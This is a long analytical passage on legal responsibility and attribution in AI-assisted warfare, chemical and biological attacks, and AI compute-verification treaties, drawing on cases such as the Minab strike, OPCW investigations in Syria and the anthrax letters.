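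Authorities elsewhere have mostly asked for information. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI in August to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Members of a Senate subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with questions.

Members of Congress have proposed several bills. The first, which came two days after OpenAI's announcement, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A bill from September would create security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Neither bill depends on identifying a culprit, since both aim to prevent harm or stop it early.

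Two later bills concern liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Hawley–Murphy bill goes further because it adds criminal liability, where the gap is widest. Its prospects are uncertain. Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his own party and with the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

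## The Minab school strike, 2026: responsibility in war when software helps choose targets

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. There is still no final count of the dead. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

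The origin of the missiles is hardly in dispute. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that by March, US military investigators had provisionally concluded that American forces were probably responsible. As in the Hugging Face intrusion, the harder question is whether anyone had a guilty mind. But armies have always killed the wrong people by mistake, so the law of war has dealt with this question for much longer than the law on hacking has.

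### How the school became a target

The American campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform from the software company Palantir. With its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises what officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg about what went wrong. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Walls and separate entrances later divided it from the military area, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings years before the war. Some American analysts noticed these changes, but their corrections never reached the main targeting database, which still listed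 the site as a Guard Corps facility.

Maven then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, according to EconoTimes' summary of the same Bloomberg investigation. Maven cut the time needed to draw up a target list from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. The officials thought some staff at US Central Command had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

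It is unclear how much difference Maven made. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. The retired general David Petraeus gave his own view in October that a person had made the final decision. According to Ynet, the UN mission found that the United States had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, planners may have had a reason to choose the building whatever Maven recommended, though Bloomberg's and the mission's accounts could both be true.

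Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That software, Maven, reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

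These statements leave a lot open, because software can work as designed and still pass on a bad record, and a person can make the final decision without having time to check it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence behind each target.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation into the strike, so almost everything the public knows about Maven's role comes from anonymous officials. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November to release them.

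### What the state answers for

The law of war treats a state's responsibility differently from that of the people who fight for it. Under a Hague convention of 1907, a state is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces. The general law of state responsibility is narrower and covers soldiers only when they act in an official capacity. Under either rule, the United States can't avoid responsibility for an American missile by blaming software, any more than it could by blaming a faulty gunsight.

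To be responsible, the state must still have broken a rule. The most relevant rule here requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A mistake made after careful checks may break no rule, however many people it kills. At Minab, the strongest evidence of a breach is that some analysts had already noticed the playground, so checking was feasible.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In the law of war, an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, even if the missile lands exactly where it was aimed. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and found no evidence that the school had a military use.

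The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding. The mission's investigators could not enter Iran. Most of the report concerns Iran's own repression of protesters, and the chair told the Human Rights Council that the report as a whole drew on interviews with 73 witnesses and on satellite images, video and documents, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). Such evidence can show what the missiles hit, but it is much weaker evidence of what American planners knew.

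### What makes it a war crime

A court generally has to find that a person meant the harm or knew about it to convict him of a war crime. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school. If he is right, no one committed the plainest version of the crime, attacking a building while knowing it is a school.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead regardless, is enough to make someone guilty of a war crime. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes certain attacks on civilians grave breaches if the attacker acted "wilfully". According to the Red Cross's commentary, that word covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia agreed in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The statute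 of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, which most lawyers think excludes recklessness.

The mission found that the United States had struck the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". That could be a war crime on the Yugoslav tribunal's reading, but it might well not be one in the International Criminal Court.

I think a more serious difficulty is that the mission attributes the awareness to "the US", while a court has to convict a person. On Bloomberg's account, the analysts who noticed the playground did not choose the target, and whoever approved it may have seen only the old record. As at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion, several people may each have known some of the facts, and perhaps none of them was reckless. Someone might still be guilty of neglecting their duties under American military law, but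 that is a much less serious offence than a war crime.

A prosecutor would also need a court. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so it could take the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction. American military courts would rely on findings that the Pentagon has not yet released.

### Command responsibility

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines, although the prosecution did not prove that he had ordered them. Under the modern rule in the International Criminal Court's statute, a military commander is criminally responsible when:

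- forces under his effective control committed a crime, partly because he failed to control them properly;
- he knew about it, or should have known in the circumstances; and
- he did not take the reasonable steps within his power to prevent it or to punish those who did it.

The rule may not cover Minab, even though "should have known" is a much lower bar than intent. It applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, so if everybody below the commander made an honest mistake, there is no crime for him to answer for.

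Assigning responsibility gets harder as software takes over more of the work. On the usual view, a machine cannot commit a war crime because it has no mind. A commander who has replaced his subordinates with machines therefore has nobody whose crimes he could have failed to prevent.

The gap is biggest the first time a weapon goes wrong. A commander who keeps using a system after learning that it hits schools knowingly takes that risk, and a court that accepts recklessness as grounds for guilt could convict him directly. So it matters a great deal whether anyone investigates. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

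### Why fighters have to be recognisable

Attackers can spare civilians only if they can tell them apart from fighters, so the law requires attackers to distinguish between the two and fighters to make themselves distinguishable. Members of regular armed forces normally wear uniform. The Third Geneva Convention requires militias and resistance groups to wear "a fixed distinctive sign recognizable at a distance" and to carry their arms openly for their members to count as prisoners of war if captured.

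Fighters can be punished severely for breaking these rules. In 1942 German saboteurs landed in the United States in uniform, changed into civilian clothes and buried the uniforms. The Supreme Court upheld their trial by military commission as unlawful combatants, and six of them were executed in the electric chair.

Perfidy is the more specific offence of inviting an enemy's trust by faking a legally protected status, then betraying that trust to kill, injure or capture him. Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian in order to get close enough to shoot. Camouflage, decoys and false radio messages are not perfidy, because they mislead the enemy about the situation without abusing his duty to spare people. Perfidy is dangerous well beyond the battle in which it happens, because a soldier who has been shot at by a man waving a white flag will hesitate to accept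 the next surrender.

Uniforms also help with attribution, because they show which state answers for a soldier, as the unmarked troops in Ukraine in 2014 did not.

### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers weapons that select their own targets. He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines such a weapon doing something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, such as killing troops who have surrendered, and asks whom we could fairly blame.

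The programmers are hard to blame if they warned the military that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. They also can't foresee everything it will do, because it learns and makes its own choices, just as parents can't foresee everything a grown-up child will do. The commander who sent it out might accept the blame, as an officer accepts the risk that a shell will miss. But Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair as the weapon becomes more autonomous, because its choices depend less on his orders. We could blame the machine itself only if we could punish it, and Sparrow doubts that a machine could suffer in the way punishment requires.

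He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are not responsible for them as an adult would be. Because nobody can fairly be blamed, he concludes that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons at all.

The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the one about the commander. A commander who knows that a weapon's choices are unpredictable and sends it into a town anyway seems to be at fault for doing so. The argument works best for a weapon that is reliable enough to make using it reasonable, but then fails in a way nobody expected. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior person could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That would identify someone to blame, but it leaves open Sparrow's original question of whether it is fair to punish someone for a decision he didn't make.

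People still made the decisions at Minab, so the strike is not a pure example of his problem, but perhaps nobody is guilty.

### Was the gap there before AI?

In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners thought the building was a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have caught the error did not show the embassy at its current address. An intelligence officer doubted the target, but the strike went ahead. Officials' account of the Minab strike is very similar, though the Belgrade bombing involved no AI system. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer, the United States paid compensation, and nobody faced a war crimes trial.

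The legal scholar Magdalena Pacholska makes this point more generally in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023). She argues that AI may complicate individual criminal responsibility but raises no unique problem for state responsibility. When it is hard to hold a state responsible for a mistaken attack, she blames older weaknesses in the law of war, which is unclear about the legal consequences of a mistake.

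I find this mostly convincing. AI changes how often the old problem arises. If a planner working by hand approves 50 targets a day and one in 1,000 is based on an outdated record, he makes such a mistake about once every 20 days. With software that lets him approve 1,000 a day, he makes one every day even if the error rate doesn't change. These numbers are invented. Software could also lower the error rate, for instance by comparing each record with recent satellite images, but Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features like that.

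Pacholska suggests that it might be fairer to treat weapons that can change their own rules of operation as agents of the state that fields them, much like its organs. The state would then be responsible for what the weapon does, as it is for a soldier who disobeys orders, and could not avoid that responsibility by arguing that no human had chosen the target.

This proposal deals with attribution but not with how to establish a breach. Whether an attack was lawful often depends on what the attacker reasonably believed, and it is hard to say what a machine reasonably believes. A court could instead ask what a careful commander would have concluded from the same data. That seems workable, although it brings back human judgment where the proposal had done without it.

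### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, proposed in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war that their autonomous weapons cause, even if no individual committed a crime. She compares these weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, whose accidents pushed courts to develop modern tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

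A later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), goes further. Crootof points out that civilians usually get nothing when a lawful attack harms them, and proposes that states should pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the attack broke any rule. Under this scheme, the Minab families would need to show only that an American missile killed their children, not what Maven did or whether the strike was reckless, careless or an unavoidable mistake.

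States already make some payments like this when it suits them. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, without admitting liability. That is about $250,000 for each victim. At the same rate, payments for 157 deaths at Minab would total about $39 million.

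This is a trivial sum for a country that can strike 1,000 targets in a day, so war torts would probably do more for victims than for deterrence. A state might even treat the payments as a fee for being careless. The rule could also reward an enemy for hiding among civilians, if the attacker had to pay for every civilian killed as a result. But Crootof's proposal does not replace criminal law, and a payment that families can count on is better than one that depends on diplomacy. The larger obstacle is that the states most likely to owe money would first have to agree to the scheme.

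### A drone that nobody claims

All of these proposals assume that somebody knows whose weapon was used. Suppose a drone flies into a fuel depot in a port in country A and kills 30 workers. It carries no markings, and its parts are sold worldwide. It found the depot using an open-weight model and sent no radio signals, so there is no control link to trace. A's hostile neighbour, B, denies involvement, and so does an armed group that B supports. A third country would be glad to see A and B at war.

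| Rule | What someone has to establish | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | Which state the act belongs to | No |
| Self-defence by force | Who attacked | No |
| War crimes | A person with a guilty mind | No |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime and his commander | No |
| War torts | Which state should pay | No |
| A's duty to spare civilians if it hits back | Nothing about the attacker | Yes |

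It is unclear even whether a war has begun. If B sent the drone, A and B are probably in an armed conflict and the law of war applies between them. If the attacker was a criminal gang, the attack is a matter for the police.

In 1987 a missile hit a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. In 2003 the International Court of Justice found insufficient evidence that Iran had fired the missile, so the attack could not justify the American action as self-defence. A state claiming self-defence today would face the same burden of proof.

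Wreckage is limited evidence of who launched an attack. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, claimed the attack, while Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran. The UN later found that the cruise missiles were of Iranian origin. That identifies who made them, but not necessarily who fired them, because a government can give its weapons to others.

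The rules on recognisability do not help A much either. A draft code of 1923, which many lawyers treat as evidence of customary law, requires military aircraft to carry national markings. But a drone that destroys itself on its target is arguably a munition, like a missile, and munitions do not need national markings. Using an unmarked drone is probably not perfidy, because the drone is not disguised as anything. The case for perfidy would be much stronger if the drone carried the markings of a medical delivery service to get past the port's defences, but there would still be nobody to charge.

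Autonomy is only part of the problem, since a person could also have flown an unmarked drone by remote control. But a remote pilot needs a radio link, which investigators can sometimes locate, and the pilot can be caught or defect. If the drone finds its own way, A has only the wreckage and whatever its intelligence services can discover. Shooting down unmarked drones doesn't require knowing who sent them, and an international fund could pay victims before anyone had identified the attacker, but neither would punish anybody.

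### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. Since 2023 a group of government experts has had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

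The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but at the end of November there was still none. Most governments favour doing more, and over 150 voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject in late 2025. The United States and Russia voted against it.

Many states want a treaty that would ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully or that escape human control, and regulate the rest. The experts' draft describes the weapons concerned as systems that can select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. As far as anyone has reported, Maven only recommended targets, so such a treaty would not have covered the strike on Minab. The treaty would do more about Sparrow's weapon, by keeping someone in charge of it. An attacker willing to send an unmarked drone would presumably ignore the treaty.

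## Chemical attacks in Syria and the 2001 anthrax letters: attribution in arms control

Most arms control treaties deal with weapons that nobody has used yet, so their inspectors rarely face a problem like the unmarked drone. A government that joins such a treaty declares how many restricted items it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors then visit and count. If they find more than the government declared, or find items at a site it left out, that government is in breach, and the inspectors don't need to find out whether a careless base commander was to blame.

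### Counting warheads

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked a missile and checked its count.

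Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. It promised to respect the limits but stopped taking part in verification, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit. The United States declared Russia noncompliant and took countermeasures. Without inspectors, the United States could judge only that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to an assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

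New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limit on the American or Russian nuclear arsenal. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification, but the United States never replied. A few days after the expiry, Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*). Everybody knew who had stopped the inspections, so attribution was never the difficulty.

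Counting has a weakness too, because inspectors can miss undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, checks that declarations are both correct and complete. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the declared sites. Completeness is much harder to check, because they have to rule out sites that nobody told them about.

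### Why Syria needed investigators

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 also relies on declarations and on inspections by the Hague-based Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and the OPCW supervised their destruction, but chemical attacks in Syria continued.

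Inspectors could not tell from the location of an attack who was responsible, because the Syrian government and several armed groups were fighting a civil war over the same towns. Traces of poison gas in a rebel-held town showed that somebody had broken the ban, but not who. The government denied every accusation and suggested that its enemies had staged attacks to discredit it. At first the OPCW sent only a fact-finding mission, which could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but could not name the attacker.

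In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, supported it. In its seventh report, in October 2017, the mechanism blamed the Islamic State for a sulfur mustard attack at Umm Hawsh and the Syrian government for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun (United Nations).

Russia rejected the mechanism's findings and demanded major reforms, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. One of its complaints was that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. On 16 November 2017 Russia vetoed a one-year renewal of the mechanism, and the next day it vetoed a one-month extension (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2017, *UN Security Council Vetoes are Normalizing Chemical Warfare*). The mechanism then closed.

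Russia has no veto at the OPCW. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that this was the Security Council's job and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019 and has published five reports.

| Report | Attack | Whom the team held responsible |
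|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017: sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018: chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018: chlorine, 43 killed | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015: sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016: chlorine, 35 named people injured | Syrian air force |

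### How the team built its cases

Sarin can often be traced to its maker because different production methods leave different impurities. For its first report, the OPCW (2020) had laboratories compare traces from Ltamenah with material from Syria's declared stockpile. The two matched closely, and the OPCW's investigators knew of no other state or group that had made sarin the same way. The attribution therefore relied on a reference sample obtained through ordinary verification.

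Other evidence also pointed to Syria. Fragments at Ltamenah very likely came from a type of bomb that only Syria built. On 30 March 2017 an Su-22 jet took off from Syria's Shayrat airbase at 5:36 and was back at 6:03, and the bomb fell at about 6:00. Only the Syrian air force flew Su-22s in the area.

The team also tested whether someone could have staged the attacks. It conceded that the crater from 30 March, on its own, was consistent with an explosion set off on the ground. But it found sarin-related traces inside bomb parts that were still sealed and very hard to open. To stage the attacks, a rebel group would have needed to collect contaminated fragments from an old test range, preserve them for years and plant them just as Syrian jets flew over. It would then have made almost no effort to publicise the attack of 24 March. Syria itself ruled out theft of its chemical weapons by insisting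 that it had never lost control of its stockpile.

Chlorine is harder to trace because industry uses it widely, so in the chlorine cases the team had to work out how the gas arrived. At Kafr Zeita it came from a damaged cylinder. In its fifth report, the OPCW (2026) describes more than 40,000 computer simulations of how the cylinder could have fallen. The damage implied an impact at about 120 metres per second, too fast for a cylinder rolled off a nearby ridge. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and no opposition group had helicopters.

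Two details at Kafr Zeita were especially hard to fake. Chlorine had turned the brass of the broken valve a red-brown colour that lasts only a short time, so nobody could have reused a cylinder from an attack years earlier. The bomb was also the first known example of a design that Syrian forces later made standard, whereas someone framing the government would have copied a design it was already known to use.

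A forger has to make all the clues agree, and whoever planted the false record in the Olympic Destroyer malware failed to do so. This is harder with an air attack than with a computer program, because the forger would have to fake wreckage, injuries, witness accounts and aircraft movements that all match.

### "Reasonable grounds"

The team states its conclusions as "reasonable grounds to believe", the usual standard for international fact-finding bodies. The standard requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. It is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction, and nobody has given it a percentage. In practice the team seems to have applied a stricter standard, because it investigated other explanations until it found none that were plausible.

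The team passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors. It cannot find a person guilty, and it cannot rule that a state has broken the convention, because the OPCW's members decide that.

In the Syrian air force cases, the team determined where the attack came from and which party was answerable for it, but found out less about culpability. For Ltamenah, it concluded that such attacks happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it could not establish who gave the orders. For Kafr Zeita, it learned that the high command had delegated authority to field commanders to use chlorine, but it could not trace the order for this particular attack. It did name the colonel whose forces controlled the helicopter, although the public version redacts his name.

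This matters less for the treaty than for a criminal trial. The convention makes a state responsible for using chemical weapons and for failing to investigate or punish their use on territory it controls. Even if a rogue pilot had dropped the cylinder, Syria would have had to investigate him.

### Objections, and an unexpected check

Russia's complaint that investigators did not visit the sites is partly justified, since many people handle battlefield evidence before investigators receive it. But until December 2024, Syria's own government refused to let the team in. The most serious dispute among specialists concerned Douma. In 2019 someone leaked an internal assessment by an OPCW inspector, who thought it more likely that the cylinders had been placed there by hand. The identification team re-examined the question with new experts and concluded in the OPCW's report on Douma (2023) that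 a helicopter had dropped them.

The fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 allowed a better test. Syria's new government gave the team documents and access to the country, the first Syrian cooperation it had received. The new leaders have a motive for blaming the old ones, so the documents alone would prove little. But the new government also found hidden munitions similar to those used in the attacks (Meijer, 2026, *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The investigators had been right about the stockpile, part of which inspectors had missed for more than a decade.

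### What happened to Syria

In April 2021 the OPCW's members took away Syria's voting rights, on a proposal from 46 countries (The Algemeiner, 2021, *Syria Loses Chemical Weapons Watchdog Voting Rights After Poison Gas Findings*). They had never done this to a member before, though Meijer calls the move largely symbolic. Russia had already blocked attempts in the Security Council to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights by consensus in July 2026 because Assad was gone and his successors were cooperating.

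The governments that punished Syria by force did so before international investigators had assigned blame. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack in April 2017, about six months before the joint mechanism blamed Syria. The United States, Britain and France struck again a week after Douma, and the OPCW team named the Syrian air force nearly five years later. The public findings came too late to guide the strikes, but they made it harder to claim that the strikes had hit an innocent party.

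The team made it more likely that anyone who used chemical weapons would be correctly named, but the formal penalty, the loss of voting rights, was probably too small to deter a government.

### The anthrax letters

Biological weapons are even harder to monitor, because the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system. Counting stocks or equipment would reveal little anyway, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, and much of the equipment is also used to make vaccines. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that included declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where a veto can block action.

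In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters included the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". In October, ABC News wrongly reported that the spores contained an additive associated with Iraq's weapons programme.

The FBI soon suspected an American scientist. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which a limited number of laboratories held. Investigators spent years on Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest". Hatfill was innocent, and in 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million.

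By then geneticists had found four unusual mutations in the spores from the letters. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain and found all four mutations in only eight of them. It linked all eight to one flask that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, looked after. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

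In 2011 a National Academies committee that reviewed the science found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source. The evidence did not prove it, partly because the FBI had not done enough to rule out the same mutations arising separately elsewhere. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to settle where the spores came from.

The rest of the evidence was circumstantial, such as Ivins's unusual night hours in the laboratory, and the case never went to trial. Even perfect genetic evidence could only have identified a flask, and other people had access to its contents. If the FBI was right, the references to Islam in the letters were a false flag, and the attacker worked in a legal laboratory that any treaty inspector would have approved.

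### Tracing engineered DNA

The anthrax spores showed no sign of genetic engineering. An engineered organism offers more evidence of who made it, because its designer chose which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. Each choice may be common, but the combination can be distinctive, like a programmer's habits in code.

In 2018 Alec Nielsen and Christopher Voigt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested whether a neural network could learn to identify the laboratory that had engineered a DNA sequence. They used more than 42,000 engineered sequences that 2,230 laboratories had deposited with Addgene, a non-profit repository that shares DNA among researchers. They trained the network on most of the sequences and tested it on others. Its top prediction was right 48 per cent of the time, and the right laboratory was among its top ten 70 per cent of the time.

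In 2020 a model by Ethan Alley and colleagues picked the correct laboratory from more than 1,300 on its first guess 70 per cent of the time. They also adjusted the model so that its stated confidence closely matched how often it was right, which an investigator needs in order to weigh the result against other evidence. A public competition later that year raised accuracy to about 82 per cent for the first guess and about 95 per cent for the top ten.

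These scores are impressive for narrowing a list of more than 1,000 suspects, but an investigator could not expect to match them. In the tests, the training data nearly always included other work from the source laboratory, whereas an attacker might have deposited nothing. If there were a 50 per cent chance that the attacker's laboratory was in the database, a model with 82 per cent accuracy would be right on its first guess about 41 per cent of the time. The sequences were also mostly plasmids, which are small loops of DNA, rather than whole pathogens. Identifying a laboratory also does not identify the person responsible, as the Maryland flask showed.

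Someone could also use the tools to frame a rival laboratory, by adjusting a design until a public model attributed it to that laboratory. If scientists increasingly let AI systems design DNA, the designs may also show less of the scientists' own habits, as happens with AI-written attack code. Attribution models are therefore best used to decide whom to investigate first.

AI may also add suspects. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI put extra biological safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards a weapon. How much help they give is hard to measure. But the FBI's method in 2001 depended on a short list of places that had the right strain and people who knew how to handle it, and AI could increase the number of those people. Records of physical supplies should remain more useful for finding suspects. Companies that make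 DNA to order know who their customers are, just as an AI vendor has logs of its accounts, although a determined attacker can use a false name or make the DNA himself.

### Can inspectors count AI?

New START worked because missiles are large and take a long time to build, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. An inspector examining a drone cannot see whether its software needs a person's permission to fire, and the drone's owner can change that with an update after the inspector leaves.

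Proposals for AI treaties therefore mostly focus on counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight of them. Four cap the computation anyone may use to train a model, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, concedes that such a cap is a stand-in for danger, which nobody yet knows how to measure well.

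Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They think inspectors could do the first two with today's methods. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so a treaty could track each one from the factory. Inspectors could watch declared data centres with cameras and power meters, repeat some of the declared work to check it and, as a last resort, switch the chips off.

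Inspectors could visit data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but this takes a lot of staff and leaves gaps between visits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests covering such gaps by recording the data that enters and leaves a data centre, so that inspectors can compare the record with what the operator declared.

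Finding hidden chips is the hardest task. Inspectors in Syria failed at the same problem, which is confirming that nothing has been left undeclared. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

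Chip sales records help investigators find hidden AI data centers, but not enough to rule them out. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million, enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. They also think a state might be able to conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the sea as a hiding place, although it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater data center large enough to train a leading model.

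Verifying a limit on AI training gets harder as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips, because the limit then has to fall and smaller sites start to matter. A treaty might then also need to restrict research, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines, and it is unclear what inspectors would count.

These proposals focus much more on finding hardware than on identifying who is responsible. As with New START, if inspectors found an undeclared data centre, the host state would have to answer for it, whoever had built it. That works less well for AI than for missiles because people rent chips over the internet. A company in one country could train a forbidden model on declared machines in another without the host government knowing. Two of the eight proposals would require firms that rent out computing power to check their customers' identities,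 which is the closest any of the eight comes to ordinary attribution.

Limits on chips also apply only before a model exists. If someone trained a dangerous model in secret and then used it in an attack, investigators would have to trace it to its maker, as the OPCW traced sarin to Syria's stockpile. The OPCW could do that because Syria had declared the stockpile and laboratories had samples of it. An AI treaty could create a similar collection by requiring developers to deposit a copy or a fingerprint of every large model, but a model trained in secret would not be in it.

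## Spoofing and AI trading agents: intent in market rules

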